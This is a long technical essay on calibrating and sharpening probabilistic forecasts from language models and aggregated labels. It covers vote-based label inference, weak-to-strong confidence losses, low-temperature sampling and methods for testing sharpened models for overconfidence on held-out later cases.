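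Rahaman and Thiery found in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, as Wu and Gales did, that averaging neural networks can make calibration worse. Both pairs recommend calibrating the final average instead of its members. The same advice suits language models, but the number of runs should also stay fixed, because a sharpening factor fitted to averages of ten runs may be much too large for a single run.

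### Agents' forecasts of their own success

A model that hedges about world events can still be overconfident about its own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, a study from February 2026, found that AI agents overestimated their chances of succeeding at tasks. A more sceptical estimate was better calibrated than the usual one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B was similarly overconfident about its answers to science questions.

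Sharpening would make such estimates worse. If an agent says it has an 80% chance of having fixed a bug, but agents that say this succeed half the time, sharpening by a factor of √3 would raise the estimate to 92% and worsen the expected Brier score from 0.34 to 0.42. Averaging several such estimates wouldn't help much if every run overlooked the same flaw in the code. A developer who uses one model both to forecast events and to judge its own work should therefore fit a separate correction for each, and expect the one for self-judgment to lower the model's confidence.

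## Training a model to be more confident than its labels

Multiplying the log-odds of a finished forecast adjusts every 70% forecast the same way, whether the supervisors knew the answer or guessed. Developers have more options during training. If they kept the individual votes, they can estimate how likely each answer is and train on that probability instead of the vote share. They can also change the loss to favor the model's own answers over the labels. Or they can leave the labels unchanged and have the trained model always pick its most likely answer. This sometimes lets it outperform the people it learned from, but it doesn't change the model's probabilities.

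### Inferring the answer from the votes

Suppose five annotators, each right 80% of the time and making independent mistakes, answer a yes-or-no question with a base rate of 50%. If they vote 4 to 1 for yes, the three-vote margin gives odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, so the probability that the answer is yes is 98.5%, although the vote share is 80%.

| Vote | How often it occurs | Majority's share of the vote | Chance that the majority is right |
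|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 80% | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 60% | 80% |

Overall, the majority is right 94% of the time, while its average share is only 81%.

A model trained on the inferred probabilities gets only part of this benefit, because it doesn't see the votes and so learns the average label over cases that look alike to it. Suppose it can recognise a kind of photograph for which the answer is always yes. With vote shares as labels it learns 80%, and with inferred probabilities it learns 90%. But there may be another kind of photograph in which some detail misleads the annotators, so that 80% of their votes are wrong:

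| Training label | Probability of the right answer where 80% of votes are right | Probability of the right answer where 80% of votes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 80% | 20% |
| Inferred probability | 90% | 10% |
| Majority answer | 94% | 6% |

The inferred probabilities have lower log loss than the vote shares only if fewer than about 14% of the photographs are misleading. For majority answers, the limit is about 12%.

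Annotators also differ in skill. If they make mistakes independently, the best rule weights each vote by the log-odds of the annotator's accuracy. One annotator who is right 90% of the time then narrowly outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, because odds of 9 to 1 are higher than combined odds of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1.

To use this rule, developers need to know how accurate each annotator is. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates this without knowing the correct answers. It starts with a guess, such as 60% for everyone, and uses it to compute a probability for every possible answer to every question. It then re-estimates each annotator's accuracy as the average probability of the answers that person gave. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

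This can work because how often annotators agree depends on how accurate they are. Suppose three annotators make independent mistakes and are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of yes-or-no questions. The first agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Because the mistakes are independent, each of these numbers is the product of two annotators' skills, where skill is twice the accuracy minus 1. The first annotator's skill squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which gives a skill of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90% without using any correct answers.

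With yes-or-no questions, annotators who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree as often as annotators who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so one has to assume that annotators do better than chance. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that this assumption is unnecessary when there are three or more possible answers, provided that mistakes are independent and all wrong answers are equally likely. How often three annotators agree is then enough to determine whether they do better than chance.

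Shared mistakes distort the estimates badly. Suppose the second and third annotators are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but they make some of the same mistakes and so agree on 80% of questions instead of 62%. The same arithmetic now puts the three accuracies at 75%, 97% and 82%. It greatly overestimates the second and third annotators and ranks the first last, although the first is the most accurate.

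### A jury of language models

Rozza and colleagues applied a simplified version of the method to nine language models with at most 3 billion parameters. The models gave eight sampled answers to each of 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The method estimated a single accuracy for each model from half of the questions, without using the correct answers, and the researchers then tested the method on the other half.

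| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
| Average of all sampled answers, equal weights | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Weights from accuracies measured with correct answers | 76.2% |
| Weights from accuracies inferred from agreement | 76.9% |

The inferred weights did about as well as weights that required an answer key, but the resulting probabilities were very poor. The average confidence in the chosen answer was 99.1%, while accuracy was 76.9%. The log loss was 4.97, worse than the 1.39 from assigning 25% to each of four options.

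Much of this overconfidence came from counting each model's eight samples as eight independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and gives the same answer eight times. The odds that the answer is right are 4 to 1 if the samples count as one piece of evidence, but 65,536 to 1 if they count as eight. The repeats mostly show that the model is consistent, which it can be even when it is wrong. When Rozza and colleagues counted the eight samples as one piece of evidence, average confidence fell to 91.7% and log loss to 0.98, while accuracy hardly changed, at 76.7%.

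That still leaves a gap of 15 points. Shared mistakes probably explain part of it. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 44% of the time, which is 10 to 12 points more than independent mistakes would produce. Models from different families gave the same wrong answer as often as models from the same family, so mixing families did not make the evidence more independent. The method also assumed a single accuracy for each model, although the best one was right on 76.5% of the multiple-choice questions and only 57.5% of the maths problems. Extending the method to allow for a wrong answer that several models are prone to give lowered accuracy slightly, to between 76.2% and 76.4%.

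Counting the samples only once can also fail in small groups, because the method can explain almost any set of answers by treating all the models as wrong. With three models, it did so in 58 of 84 groups, where average accuracy fell to 15.8%. Developers can detect this without knowing the correct answers by checking how often the method agrees with the most common answer. On one split of the data, the failed fits agreed with it on 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the others. No group failed this way when each sample counted separately and the method started from its usual guess. A developer could therefore count every sample when choosing the answers, then recalibrate the probabilities on questions with known answers before using them as labels.

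### Rewarding the model's own confident answers

A large model may be able to answer questions that its supervisors get wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether training could bring out this ability. They trained small language models on correct answers, had them label new questions, and fine-tuned larger "student" models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. Each student had only one supervisor, so any excess caution did not come from averaging. But an ordinary loss still rewards the student for copying its supervisor's uncertainty and mistakes.

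Their remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss. Write w for the supervisor's probability of yes and q for the student's. Let h be the student's own answer turned into a hard label, which is 1 if q is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. The loss is

(1 − a) × cross-entropy(w, q) + a × cross-entropy(h, q).

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so this is the same as training on the single label (1 − a)w + ah. The weight a rose from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. With a threshold of 50%, the labels become:

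| Supervisor's label | Student favours yes, a = 0.5 | Student favours yes, a = 0.75 | Student favours no, a = 0.5 | Student favours no, a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 85% | 92.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

This differs from multiplying log-odds, which leaves a 50% prediction at 50%. Here, if the student's probability of yes is just above 50%, its new label is at least 75%, even when the supervisor's label was 50%. How far the label moves depends on the weight the developer chose, not on how often the student is right.

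The gradual start also matters because once a reaches 0.5, a label can't by itself change the student's answer. If the student's answer is no and the supervisor's label is 90% yes, the combined label is 45% yes, which still favours no. Early in training, when a is 0.25, the combined label would be 67.5% and would pull the student towards yes. Training on other examples may still change the student's answer later.

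Burns and colleagues set the threshold in each batch so that exactly half of the examples were above it, rather than fixing it at 50%, because about half of the answers in their datasets were yes. If only 20% of the answers were yes, the same rule would push at least 30% of the examples towards a false yes. When the answers are unbalanced, they advise computing the threshold from the supervisor's predictions.

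The results varied by task. The researchers measured the accuracy gap between the supervisor and a model of the student's size trained on correct answers, then calculated how much of that gap the student closed. On 22 language datasets, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. On chess puzzles, the best method was a chain of models, each a little larger than the one that labelled its data. For predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary training usually closed only about 10% of the gap, and further training on the same kind of text without labels helped most.

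These figures all measure accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the model's probability falls, so the improvement must have come from changes in some of the answers. Burns and colleagues found that students trained with the confidence loss copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but this doesn't show whether such a student is right 90% of the time when it gives an answer 90% probability.

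They also tried labels made by multiplying the supervisor's odds by the student's, which looks like the correct way to pool separate evidence when the base rate is 50%. If the student's probability is 80% and the supervisor's is 70%, the new label is 90%. But once the student has moved to 90%, the next label is 96%, because the formula counts the supervisor's 70% again. With enough training, the student would approach 100% from a single 70% label. In early tests on two language tasks, this method beat ordinary training but did worse than the main confidence loss.

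### When to trust a weak supervisor

The confidence loss pushes the student towards its own answer whether or not it is reliable on the subject. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead choose the training label separately for each question. They use a separate set of science questions with known answers to train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. When that estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

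In the harder of their two tests, GPT-2 supervised a model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about science (SciQ), short passages (BoolQ) and everyday stories (CosmosQA):

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student trained on its labels | Student with the confidence loss | Student with the selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
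| BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss made the student less accurate than its supervisor. With a stronger supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters, the same loss raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%. Whether the loss helps therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the task.

The selective method depends on how well the student can estimate whether it will answer a question correctly. A standard test pairs a question that the model answers correctly with one that it gets wrong, and measures how often the first has the higher estimate. Guessing would score 50%. The estimator scored 89% on SciQ, whose questions resemble its training data, but only 48% on maths problems. The estimator may also be responding partly to whether a proposed answer is right. Each of the six published examples shows the model a question with a proposed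 answer to accept or reject. The three with estimates of 99.6% have correct answers, and the three with estimates near 13% have near misses, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Six examples are too few to establish the pattern. Lang and colleagues measured the students' accuracy but not their calibration.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the supervisor's internal state to decide which labels to trust. They train a small network to predict from that state whether each label is correct, then keep only the labels with the highest scores. In one test, a supervisor that solved 4.3% of problems from the AIME, a difficult maths competition, supplied labels for a larger model. The larger model's accuracy rose from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% after training on correct answers.

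A model with 14 billion parameters reached 44.1% accuracy on chess puzzles when trained on filtered labels, compared with 39.9% when trained on the official solutions. About 5% of the filtered labels disagreed with the official solution, and Stockfish, a strong chess program, rated some of those moves better. When the researchers replaced the labels that disagreed with the official moves, accuracy fell only to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles.

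Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured calibration only for the trust scores, with an expected calibration error of 0.02 for chess, 0.03 for general knowledge, and between 0.11 and 0.14 for maths. They report only accuracy for the students, which is a serious omission because filtering can cause overconfidence. In the chess test, 95% of the labels that survived the filter were correct, and they came mostly from easier puzzles. A student that learned its confidence from those labels could be about 95% confident in its answers, yet the student solved 44% of the test puzzles. Developers who filter labels should check the student's confidence on unfiltered questions.

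### Which supervisors to choose

Training only on the most accurate of several supervisors may produce a worse model. Suppose one annotator often clicks the wrong button, and another rarely does but always overrates long essays. Even if the first is less accurate overall, a model trained on thousands of essays can't predict the wrong clicks, so they mostly average out. It can easily learn to overrate long essays.

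Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that are linear in their labels: training on a mixture of two supervisors' labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each. Only the label errors that a student can represent affect its predictions. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

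Which situation applies can't be determined from the supervisors' answers alone. Li and Cai construct two cases in which each of two supervisors gives the same labels in both cases, but the truth differs. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the cases, so weights inferred from agreement, as in the jury of language models, may not be the best ones for training. Finding the best weights requires some correct labels. The number required depends mainly on how many supervisors are being compared and how noisy the correct labels are, not on the size of the student's representation.

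The theory concerns squared error rather than calibration, and all the experiments use artificial data. Li and Cai do cite evidence from real models. Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that a student gains more when its supervisor's strengths complement its own. For averaged supervision, this suggests training a student on each candidate panel's labels and comparing the students' Brier scores on a few hundred questions with known outcomes.

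### Low temperature as a majority vote

A model can also outperform its supervisors without any change to the labels or the loss. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the moves of human chess games from Lichess. Each model saw only games between players below a certain rating, to test whether it could play better than all of them.

A model trained on many players' moves can't, at least in theory, outperform the best of them if it chooses moves in proportion to its probabilities. Its probabilities are the average of the players' own, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this under the assumption that every player contributes equally in every position. They also prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most likely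 move would.

The likeliest move is the one that most players would choose, so lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote. Suppose four of ten players find the best move in a position and six make a mistake. The model gives the best move 40%. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move if the six make different mistakes | Chance of the best move if the six make the same mistake |
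|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% | 2% |

The method needs players who make different mistakes, so that each mistake gets only 10% and the best move wins. If all six players fall into the same trap, the method picks that mistake instead.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on players rated below 1,000 or below 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated below 1,500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the 1,500 dataset. In common positions, its moves varied less than those in the 1,300 dataset, which varied less than those in the 1,000 dataset. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player is roughly a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player is not a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. This is plausible, but a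 limit on how well the models could play would also explain why none of them went far beyond 1,500. They had only 50 million parameters and had to follow each game from a written list of moves.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally blunder.

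### Better choices and better probabilities

The chess models chose better moves at low temperature, but their probabilities would have been very poor forecasts. At a temperature of 0.001, a model puts almost 100% probability on one move. That move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. The false certainty doesn't harm a player, who needs only a good move, but someone who used the probability to decide how much to bet on the move would lose heavily.

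Sharpening a yes-or-no forecast moves it further from 50% without changing which answer is more likely. It therefore can't improve the accuracy of a model that already gives its more likely answer, but it can improve the accuracy of one that picks answers at random according to its probabilities. Suppose a model's forecasts of 70% are perfectly calibrated. If it answers yes 70% of the time, it is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. If a developer sharpens the 70% to 81%, it is right on about 62%, even though the forecast is now overconfident. A developer who tests sharpening by grading one sampled answer per question will therefore always find that more sharpening is better, as long as the more likely answers are usually right.

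Sharpening away from a base rate other than 50% can change which answer the model favours. For example, when the base rate is 90%, an average of 70% can fall to 47%. Learning which supervisors to trust can also change the favoured answer. In these cases accuracy is a relevant test, but the probabilities still need to be checked afterwards.

### Training on the model's own consensus

The difference between choices and probabilities matters most when a model learns from its own majority answers. The developer asks the model each question many times and trains it with the most common answer as the label, so this method needs no supervisor or answer key.

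Suppose every question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. On 70% of the questions, the model gives the right answer in 60% of its samples. On the other 30%, it gives the wrong answer in 60% of its samples. If training succeeds completely, the model always gives what used to be its most common answer:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sampled answer | 54% | 70% |
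| Accuracy of the most common answer | 70% | 70% |
| Share of samples that give the most common answer | 60% | 100% |

After training, one sampled answer is as good as a vote of many samples was before, which saves computing time. But the model's most common answers are no more accurate. Its confidence in them rose from 60% to 100% while their accuracy stayed at 70%, so it went from 10 points underconfident to 30 points overconfident. Raising its confidence to 70% would have been correct, but nothing in this kind of training stops the increase there.

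Conflicts among human labels limit a model's confidence. If annotators make random mistakes on 20% of similar questions, the model learns to be 80% confident. A model's own most common answer to a question is nearly the same every time, even when it is wrong, so a model trained on these answers can learn its mistakes with complete confidence. The confidence loss has the same weakness, although the supervisor's share of the label limits how confident the student can become.

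The jury's method also learns from its own consensus. Giving the same samples eight times as much weight made it much more confident but hardly more accurate. This changed only how the models' answers were combined, but the cause is the same, since repeating an answer adds no evidence about whether it is right.

Outside information makes a large difference. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of increasingly large models on chess puzzles, with each model labelling puzzles for the next. Without a filter, the last model solved 39.1% of the test puzzles, only one point more than when it learned directly from the smallest model. With a filter trained on known solutions, it solved 48.2% after training through the chain and 44.1% after direct training.

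Developers who want to use a model's consensus can keep its majority answers and lower the confidence of the labels. To set that confidence, they can take questions with known answers, group them by the size of the majority, and record how often the majority is right in each group. In the example above, a 60% majority is right 70% of the time, so the label for such an answer should be 70% instead of 100%. They should measure these rates before training and keep the labels fixed, because after training every majority will be close to unanimous and its size will no longer distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones.

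## Testing a sharpened model for overconfidence

A sharpening factor or a training method that raises a model's confidence can work well on the cases developers used to fit it and still make the model overconfident on new ones. To check for this, developers need cases with known outcomes that they didn't use for fitting.

### Setting aside later cases

The test cases should be later than the fitting cases, because a random split puts closely related cases on both sides. If two questions concern the same election, a factor fitted to one is in effect fitted to the outcome of the other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* avoids this by splitting its questions by date. Its training questions all resolved before March 2026. It used questions released in March and April to choose between versions of its model, and questions released from 10 May to 5 July for the final test. Murphy acknowledges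 that some older calibration results used a weaker split, in which forecasts of the test questions for other dates could remain in the fitting data. Those results may be too optimistic.

Gains often become less certain on later cases. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined language models' forecasts with existing ones from markets, crowds and statistical models, using weights learned from earlier outcomes. On the 4,974 questions used during development, the Brier score improved by 0.0025, with a 95% interval of 0.0014 to 0.0037. On 1,173 later questions that they had held out, the improvement was 0.0023, but the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which is compatible with both the full earlier gain and no gain.

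Testing on old questions can also leak the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. Search engines also leak answers, because pages with old dates often contain later news. Leaks matter especially when testing for overconfidence, because they make a model right more often than it would be without them, so sharpening looks better in the test than it will in use. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer would be known by the test date. They also advise against trusting a model's stated knowledge cutoff, and treat its release date as the safe limit.

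### The slope and the scores

The first test is the regression used in Platt scaling, run on the test cases with the sharpened log-odds as the score. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains how to read the slope. The target is 1, and forecasts are too extreme if the slope is lower and too moderate if it is higher. Multiplying the sharpening factor by the slope gives the factor that would have been right. If developers sharpened by 1.73 and the slope is 0.8, they should have used 1.73 × 0.8 = 1.38. In one of the paper's examples, a model of coronary artery disease built on patients from 18 hospitals had a slope of 0.63 when other researchers tested it in Innsbruck. On that slope alone, a forecast of 90% should have been 80%.

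Small tests give very uncertain slopes. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a slope of 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 1.09, from 160 women, 23 of whom had the condition. If a model's sharpened forecasts are all 81% or 19%, a slope of 0.8 has an interval of about 0.5 to 1.1 with 100 independent cases and 0.64 to 0.96 with 400. So when the test is small, an interval that includes 1 is only weak evidence that the model isn't overconfident.

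The next step is to compare the Brier score and log loss before and after sharpening. Developers should subtract one score from the other for each case and then average the differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of that average for independent cases:

SE = √(variance of the differences / number of cases).

Suppose the original forecasts are 70% or 30%, sharpening moves them to 81% or 19%, and the favoured answer is right 81% of the time. With 400 questions, the expected improvement in Brier score is 0.012. Pairing the scores by question gives a standard error of 0.004, so the improvement is clear. Treating the two averages as if they came from different questions gives 0.014, which is too large to detect the improvement. Pairing helps because some questions are much harder than others. In Murphy's experiments, differences between questions accounted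 for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between forecasting methods for only 2.7%.

Developers should then repeat these tests by topic, source and time horizon, since an overall slope of 1 could come from slopes of 0.7 on politics and 1.3 on economics. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries. The best had an average slope of 0.85, but the plausible range for a new country was 0.45 to 1.25.

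Slopes for small groups are noisy, and among 20 well-calibrated topics, one will typically fall outside its 95% range by chance. Tiwari and colleagues handle a similar problem by mixing each source's own estimate with the overall one. The source's own estimate gets a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions, so the weight is one sixth with 10 questions and half with 50. Developers could combine sharpening factors in the same way.

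### What calibration curves and calibration error can hide

A calibration curve plots how often events happened against the forecasts. It can reveal errors that the slope doesn't show, such as overconfidence at 99% in a model that is well calibrated at 70%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum for the curve of 200 cases where the event happened and 200 where it didn't. Expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number, but has several weaknesses.

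One problem with measuring calibration is that it can favour a forecaster who always states the base rate over a more informative one. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others.

| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
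|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Picks out five front-runners | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

The second forecaster has the worse calibration error but the better Brier score and log loss.

Opposite errors can also cancel. If a model's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time in politics and 100% of the time in economics, with equally many forecasts in each, the curve shows no error at 90%. Errors can also cancel when forecasts with slightly different probabilities are grouped together. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error without further assumptions.

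Random variation pushes the usual estimate in the other direction. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because observed frequencies never match the forecasts exactly. If such a model's forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and developers sort them into ten groups, the expected error is about 10 percentage points with 100 forecasts and 1 point with 10,000. The estimate also depends on the number of groups. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that going from 10 groups to 20 changed GPT-5.2's calibration error by up to about 13% of its value, because the model kept stating the same few round numbers.

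### The cost of a wrong 99%

Sharpening 95% by √3 gives 99.4%. The two possible mistakes have the same Brier penalty but very different log losses:

| Mistake | Increase in expected log loss | Increase in expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening to 99.4% when 95% was right | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Staying at 95% when 99.4% was right | 0.032 | 0.002 |

If these are the only two possibilities, sharpening lowers the expected log loss only when the chance that 99.4% is right exceeds 66%.

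The difference between 95% and 99.4% barely affects the Brier score, because the score depends on the distance between probabilities and these two are close. But 95% implies one failure in 20, while 99.4% implies one in 165. When a failure happens, moving from 95% to 99.4% raises the Brier penalty from 0.90 to 0.99 and the log loss from 3.0 to 5.1.

A Brier score averaged over many kinds of question can hide overconfidence about rare events. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing, and sharpening moves the forecast away from 50%, from 1% to 0.035%. The expected Brier score rises by 0.0001, or about 1%, while the expected log loss rises by 0.024, or more than 40%. If a repair costs $1 million and prevents a failure that would cost $500 million, the owner should repair whenever the chance of failure is above 0.2%. An owner who relied on the sharpened forecast would skip the repair and lose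 an average of $4 million more per dam. Developers should therefore use log loss or, if they know which decisions depend on the forecasts, add up the cost of those decisions.

Decision-based measures can also reverse a choice between models. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of two million British patients that compared two models of cardiovascular risk. NICE Framingham was very slightly better than QRISK2 at ranking patients, but overestimated their risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

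Wrongly recorded outcomes can dominate log loss. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows every true probability exactly, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They calculate that if 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the forecaster gets a better log loss by never going below 3.8% or above 96.2%. Developers should therefore check the recorded outcomes of the model's confident forecasts, including hits as well as misses, because correcting only the misses would make the model look better than it is.

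### Tests built on one election

Linked outcomes can make an overconfident forecaster look skilful. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone secretly flips a fair coin. Every later flip then has a 2/3 chance of heads if the hidden coin landed heads, or 1/3 if it landed tails. Forecasters must commit to their probabilities before seeing any flips, so the calibrated forecast for each one is 50%. An overconfident forecaster bets that the hidden coin landed heads and gives every flip a 2/3 chance of heads.

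| Forecast of heads | Log loss if the hidden coin is heads | Log loss if it is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

In a long contest, the second forecaster beats the calibrated one about half the time, despite having a worse average score. The second forecaster wins whenever more than 58.5% of the flips are heads. Adding flips doesn't change this, because the share of heads just gets closer to either 67% or 33%. If a third forecaster always says 1/3, the calibrated forecaster almost never comes first.

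Sharpening can improve a test score in the same way. Suppose a model gives the favourite a 70% chance in each of 50 states, and one national polling error decides them all. The favourites win everywhere in 70% of elections and lose everywhere in the rest, so 70% is correct. Sharpening to 81% lowers the log loss by 0.15 when the favourites win and raises it by 0.47 when they lose, for an average increase of 0.037. But a developer who tests on one election has a 70% chance of concluding that sharpening works. The paired interval would have zero width, because the difference in loss is the same in every state. A test on hundreds of share prices in one month has the same problem if a single market move decides most of them.

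Real elections are less extreme, but they can still show the problem. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) compared a statistical model with a prediction market on one US presidential election, and adding or removing a single state could sharply shift the calibration curves.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and changing the forecast date as well as the resolution date. If every forecast is made in September 2024, questions resolving in 2025 and 2026 share the same uncertainty about that year's presidential election. They also warn that when many systems compete on one set of linked questions, the winner's skill is probably overstated. The same problem arises when a developer tries many sharpening factors and keeps the best.

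### How many independent cases there are

If n cases come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 cases:

| Cases per group | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 | Effective number if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | 455 | 200 |
| 20 | 513 | 149 | 50 |
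| 250 | 74 | 13 | 4 |

A single group of questions with correlation ρ can't provide more than 1/ρ independent cases, however large it is. If the correlation is 0.05, a thousand questions about one election count as at most 20 independent ones.

Even tiny correlations matter in large groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of similarly ranked language models on an exam with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation of the score differences within a subject was only 0.001, but allowing for it increased the number of questions needed by a factor of 1.88, and by a factor of 31.5 for one pair.

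Developers don't have to guess the correlation if they have many groups. They can use Miller's clustered standard error instead. To calculate it, they subtract the average difference from each case's difference, add up the results within each group, square each group's total and sum the squares. They then take the square root of that sum and divide it by the number of cases. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions carried roughly a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. With only one group, though, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

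### Testing without outcomes

When a question will take years to resolve, such as whether a law will still be in force in 2035, developers can test the model on related questions that resolve soon, like whether a committee will approve a bill this month. These proxy questions should have the same supervisors and similar evidence. But Paleka and colleagues caution that success over short horizons may not carry over to long ones, and volunteers in the geopolitical tournaments were most overconfident when a question was far from resolving. Developers can get some warning of this by comparing the slope at one week, one month and six months. If it falls as the horizon lengthens, the long-range forecasts probably need less sharpening than the proxies suggest.

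When the answer already exists but nobody has recorded it, as in many labelling tasks, experts can judge a random sample of cases. They should have more evidence than the supervisors had, and they shouldn't see the model's forecasts. Even if they find no mistakes in the sample, the model may still make some elsewhere. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a check of 50 automatically approved groups of questions that found no errors, which still allowed an error rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, developers would need 59 correct answers in a row to show that a model is right more than 95% of the time, and about 500 to show that it is right 99.4% of the time. Experts can also share the supervisors' mistakes, which a larger sample would not correct.

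Consistency checks can reveal a badly chosen centre for sharpening without using outcomes or experts. Suppose four equally matched candidates each have a 25% chance of winning an election. Sharpening each forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by √3 turns it into 13%, so the four add up to only 52%. But passing such checks is not evidence of calibration. A model that gives 70% for an event and 30% against it will give 81% and 19% after sharpening, and these still add up to 100% even if 81% is wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts for related questions, it removed every inconsistency they measured but worsened the Brier score by 4%.

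If none of these methods gives clear evidence, the sensible default is to leave the model's confidence alone. The supervisors may have been overconfident, and sharpening a model that doesn't need it increases log loss more than failing to sharpen one that does. Tiwari and colleagues' system follows this default, returning the existing forecast unchanged until 150 earlier questions have resolved. Waiting also does little harm, since developers who save the original outputs can sharpen them later.

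### When to refit

A factor applies to a particular combination of supervisors, model and questions, so developers should test it again when they replace supervisors, change how many labels or runs they average, rewrite the labelling instructions, switch to a new model or give the model new information. The old questions may be useless for testing a new model, because it could have learned their outcomes in training. Unless the change was small, a factor of 1 is safer than the old factor until enough new cases resolve.

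Calibration can also drift when the system hasn't changed, as it did on Metaculus when the crowd became less cautious. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment, where better embryo freezing and a move towards transferring fewer embryos at a time can make older predictions of success unreliable. They suggest that an update may start with the intercept, and that refitting the whole model works best with a relatively large new sample. For a sharpened model, this means correcting a change in the base rate first and altering the factor only if the slope on recent cases clearly differs from 1. Developers should schedule these checks in advance and keep a fresh set of later cases for each one, because cases used to adjust the factor can no longer test it.
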